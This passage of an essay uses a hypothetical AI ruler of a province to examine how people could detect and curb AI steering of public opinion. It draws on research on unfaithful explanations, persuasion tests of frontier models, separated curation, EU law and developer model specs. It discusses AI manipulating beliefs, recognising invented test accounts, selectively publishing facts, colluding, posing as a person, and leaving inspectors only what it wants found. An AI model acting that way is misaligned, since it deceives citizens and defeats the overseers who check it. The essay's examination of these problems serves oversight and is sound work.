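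In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and shape what other people know. They want these systems to give much fuller explanations that show their evidence, how they weighed conflicting sources, and what would overturn their conclusions. If the ruler said household rationing was the better plan unless the eastern wells fell below a certain level, the teacher could go and measure them.

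But the ruler's stated reasons might not be its actual ones. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models often produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. They also cite research showing that people may ignore a complex explanation, or trust a system more just because it gave one. Methods for examining a model's internal computations might eventually show which evidence it used, but nobody knows whether they will work on the largest models.

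Inspectors can test what a system does instead of relying on explanations. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures how often leading models try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme claims. In August 2025, several models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. In the later round of tests, GPT and Claude models improved and Gemini got worse. Inspectors in the province could test the system in the same way by opening accounts in the names of invented farmers and pensioners, recording what each account was shown, and applying the opposite-conclusion test to the ranking.

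A superintelligent ruler might recognise that the farmers are invented and treat them fairly. The inspectors would also have to test many subjects because, as King reports, an AI's success at manipulation in one area did not predict its success in another. The AI was least effective on health, so the inspectors would learn little about the ruler's advice on water from a good result on its medical advice.

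Inspectors can check facts even if they are much less intelligent than the ruler. Suppose the ruler publishes readings for 1,000 wells and 50 of them are false. An inspector who measures 50 wells chosen at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one false reading. But if the ruler chooses the wells, the inspector may find none. Measuring wells also won't expose a ruler that publishes only true readings but selects which ones to publish to suit its plan.

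### Separating government from curation

If steering is so hard to detect, it may be better to deny the ruler the means to do it. The ruler could keep the power to set water rations while a separate body ran the feeds, the search engine and the summaries. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for dividing power in this way, starting from the claim that some AI systems now act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies. It distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and borrows from constitutional law to spread them among these four groups. An AI could then have authority to govern without also controlling what people know and the stories they hear.

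This would stop the ruler from ranking reports, shortening essays, sending coordinated private messages or showing people a misleading sample of their neighbours' opinions. The ruler would still choose which facts to gather, so the province would also need an independent statistics office.

The separation could fail if the new body depended on the ruler for money, electricity or computers. A ruler that controlled the police could also take the feeds back. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because it needs institutions that can already distribute power. A province that had handed everything to one ruler would have to rebuild those institutions first.

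Even a ruler that respected its separation from the curators could tailor its writing to rank highly. If the curators favoured calm, well-sourced reports, it could produce a thousand of them overnight. The curators could respond by limiting it to one official statement per dispute. The curators might also start steering opinion themselves, though they would have no power to enforce the plan they favoured. The province could then replace them, or it could let several such bodies compete.

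### Letting people choose their ranking

The province could let each person pick a ranking system instead of appointing curators. A hydrologist might offer one that puts reports with original measurements first, and a parents' group might offer another.

The browser extension that moved hostile posts down people's feeds on X is an early example. According to Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*, the researchers built it without the platform's cooperation and have published the code so others can create their own rankings. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said until then only the platforms had been able to understand and shape their algorithms.

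However, an extension like this can only reorder the posts that a platform sends. If the ruler leaves the teacher's essay out of the feed, no ranking can restore it, so people who write rankings would need access to everything that anyone has published. They would also need the full texts, because reordering posts doesn't correct a slanted summary.

Many people would never choose a ranking for themselves. Suppose the ruler's ranking shifts its readers' opinions by ten points. If one person in ten switches to a ranking that shifts nobody, average opinion in the province still moves by nine points. If half switch, it moves by five. Most participants in the X experiment had kept the default feed, so the choice of default may matter more than the number of alternatives. The province could have no default and ask everyone to choose when they open an account, though people might then pick whatever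 the ruler's assistant recommended.

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) already gives people a limited choice over how online services recommend content to them. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). Article 27 also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations.

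These rules restrict tailoring more than steering. A feed could comply while putting the same eight reports in favour of household rationing at the top of everyone's screen. In persuasion experiments, tailoring added very little, so losing it might not reduce the ruler's influence much. But the ruler would find it harder to tell different people different things, and neighbours who saw the same list could at least discuss what was missing from it. The company may also keep the profiled feed as the default.

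Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make a broader criticism of applying platform and data protection law to AI. They argue that these laws mostly treat harm as a violation of one person's rights, which leaves little room to object to how AI systems reorganise public discussion. A farmer may be able to complain about what a company did with her data, but her complaint wouldn't address a five-point shift in opinion in every village.

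### Other AIs, libraries and meeting halls

Several independently run AI systems could expose one another's omissions, as the theory of competing persuaders predicts. But Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data may all frame problems the same way, and that AI agents might collude.

One proposed remedy is to give every agent a secure digital credential that identifies its owner, its model version and the main data behind it. A reader who asked ten assistants about the water plan could then see that eight ran on the same model, and count their agreement as one opinion. But records of who made and passed on each text could also help a ruler watch its citizens. The province might require credentials for machines and exempt people, but then an AI would have a reason to pose as a person.

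Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy systems disagree, a third could examine the records of both and settle the matter. In the province, whoever ran the third system would then hold much of the power that the arrangement was supposed to spread out.

They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them locally and internationally. A province with a sanctuary could look up how its wells behaved in earlier droughts, even if the ruler's search engine stopped showing those records. The sanctuary would help less with this month's readings, which somebody still has to collect. Public broadcasters could collect them if they had their own reporters and a budget the ruler couldn't cut, but if they just rewrote the ruler's announcements,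 they would only give it another channel.

Meeting in person keeps the ruler out of the conversation itself. For example, 150 residents chosen by lot could spend a weekend in a school hall, with their phones switched off, questioning witnesses from both sides. No AI assistant would complete their sentences, and they would all hear the same speeches. If the topic were the water supply, residents could correct a speaker who was wrong about their own wells.

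Whoever writes the briefing papers and invites the witnesses can still steer such an assembly, so the members should be able to call witnesses of their own. They would also arrive with opinions formed over years of reading the ruler's feed. If the province has a million people and holds one assembly a month, the average resident will serve about once in 550 years. Nearly everyone would learn about an assembly's conclusions secondhand, perhaps in a two-sentence summary. Delivering a printed copy of its report with the ballot would avoid that, at least for important votes.

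### Limits on what the ruler may say

The ruler could also agree to give its reasons openly and not to campaign on questions about its own authority.

Requiring the ruler to give its reasons openly would rule out hidden remarks and slanted autocomplete. The ruler might still be just as persuasive, but critics could see its arguments and reply to them.

The ban on campaigning is harder to apply. Suppose the province is voting on whether to take the feeds away from the ruler, and only the ruler knows how flood warnings would work without them. Explaining this would give people a reason to vote its way, but without the explanation they would be missing important information. The province could let the ruler submit one written statement several months before the vote and publish a reply of equal length beside it. The ruler could then answer further questions on the public record.

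The ruler could also campaign without mentioning the vote. It could repair every road the month before, or spend years telling people how badly earlier governments had handled floods, without breaking any rule about speech. Letting someone else set the date of the vote would address the timing of the repairs, but would do little about the years of criticism.

### What developers promise and the law forbids

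AI companies have made some similar promises about systems that don't govern anyone. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic describes the constitution as its current thinking, not meant as a rigid legal document, although it sets fixed limits on some especially high-stakes behaviour. The company trains Claude on these principles, but users who think Claude has ignored them cannot take their complaint to a court.

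OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI told its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The *Model Spec* (2025) also committed OpenAI to not letting anyone use the models for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". In March 2026, OpenAI made a promise more directly relevant to the province in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It said it would never use its own behind-the-scenes instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the chatbot's objectivity on purpose.

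In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

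The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, that whoever occupies the top level can change the other rules. This weakness is tolerable in a company whose customers can leave. An AI ruler at the top of its own chain of command could promise objectivity and revise that promise the same day.

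Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in the third version of its safety framework. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The company must then reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public.

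The threshold would not apply to the AI ruler. It covers hostile outsiders misusing a model through conversations with it, but not feeds or a developer that steers its own users. The company considers ordinary controls such as background checks enough to deal with misuse by insiders. It also calls the threshold exploratory and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 text, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does include a section on independent testing for manipulation, but the company still makes the decision.

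The EU's AI Act (2024) legally binds public authorities as well as companies. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique significantly distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

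If the province had such a law, the teacher's neighbours might persuade a court that the ruler had changed their votes. They would have more trouble showing that an accurate two-sentence summary was a manipulative technique. They would probably fail to prove harm, because the ruler could point to wells that still had water. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a ruler might well classify its control of information as national security.

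Marchal and colleagues would give the public much more say by having citizens, experts and community representatives decide how much error is acceptable before an AI may work unsupervised in fields such as medicine and law. They also want public logs of important model updates and a process for retracting false outputs. No one is required to follow these proposals, including the company the researchers work for.

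### The auditor's dependence

All of these arrangements need someone who can check the ruler without relying on it for information. The Digital Services Act shows how hard this is even with ordinary companies. It requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, but the platforms pay for the audits and hold most of the data the auditors examine. Vetted researchers can also get data through a regulator, which helps, but the data still come from the platform.

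An inspector of the AI ruler could depend on it in more ways. She might read its logs on its computers, interpret them with an assistant it had trained, and judge the results using what its courses had taught her about groundwater. Even if she were completely honest, she might find only what the ruler had left for her to find.

She doesn't need to be independent in everything, though. The teacher can measure a well with a rope and a tape, and a foreign university can store his readings where the ruler can't alter them. The ruler could also deposit sealed forecasts of next year's well levels, which inspectors would later compare with their own measurements, giving people an independent record of its accuracy. People still wouldn't know whether to believe a forecast for 2080, or whether a ruler that was honest about wells was also honest about itself.

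Some people also have to keep the skills needed to evaluate information themselves. Marchal and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI to process information will gradually lose the ability to judge it, while the amount of information outgrows anyone's capacity to check it. The province would therefore have to train hydrologists to do by hand the work that the ruler already does faster, better and for free.

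After the inspectors had gone 20 years without finding a false reading, the ruler could truthfully point out that their salaries would pay for a new pump. The province would then have to discuss whether it still needed inspectors, and most people would read about the question in the ruler's feed.
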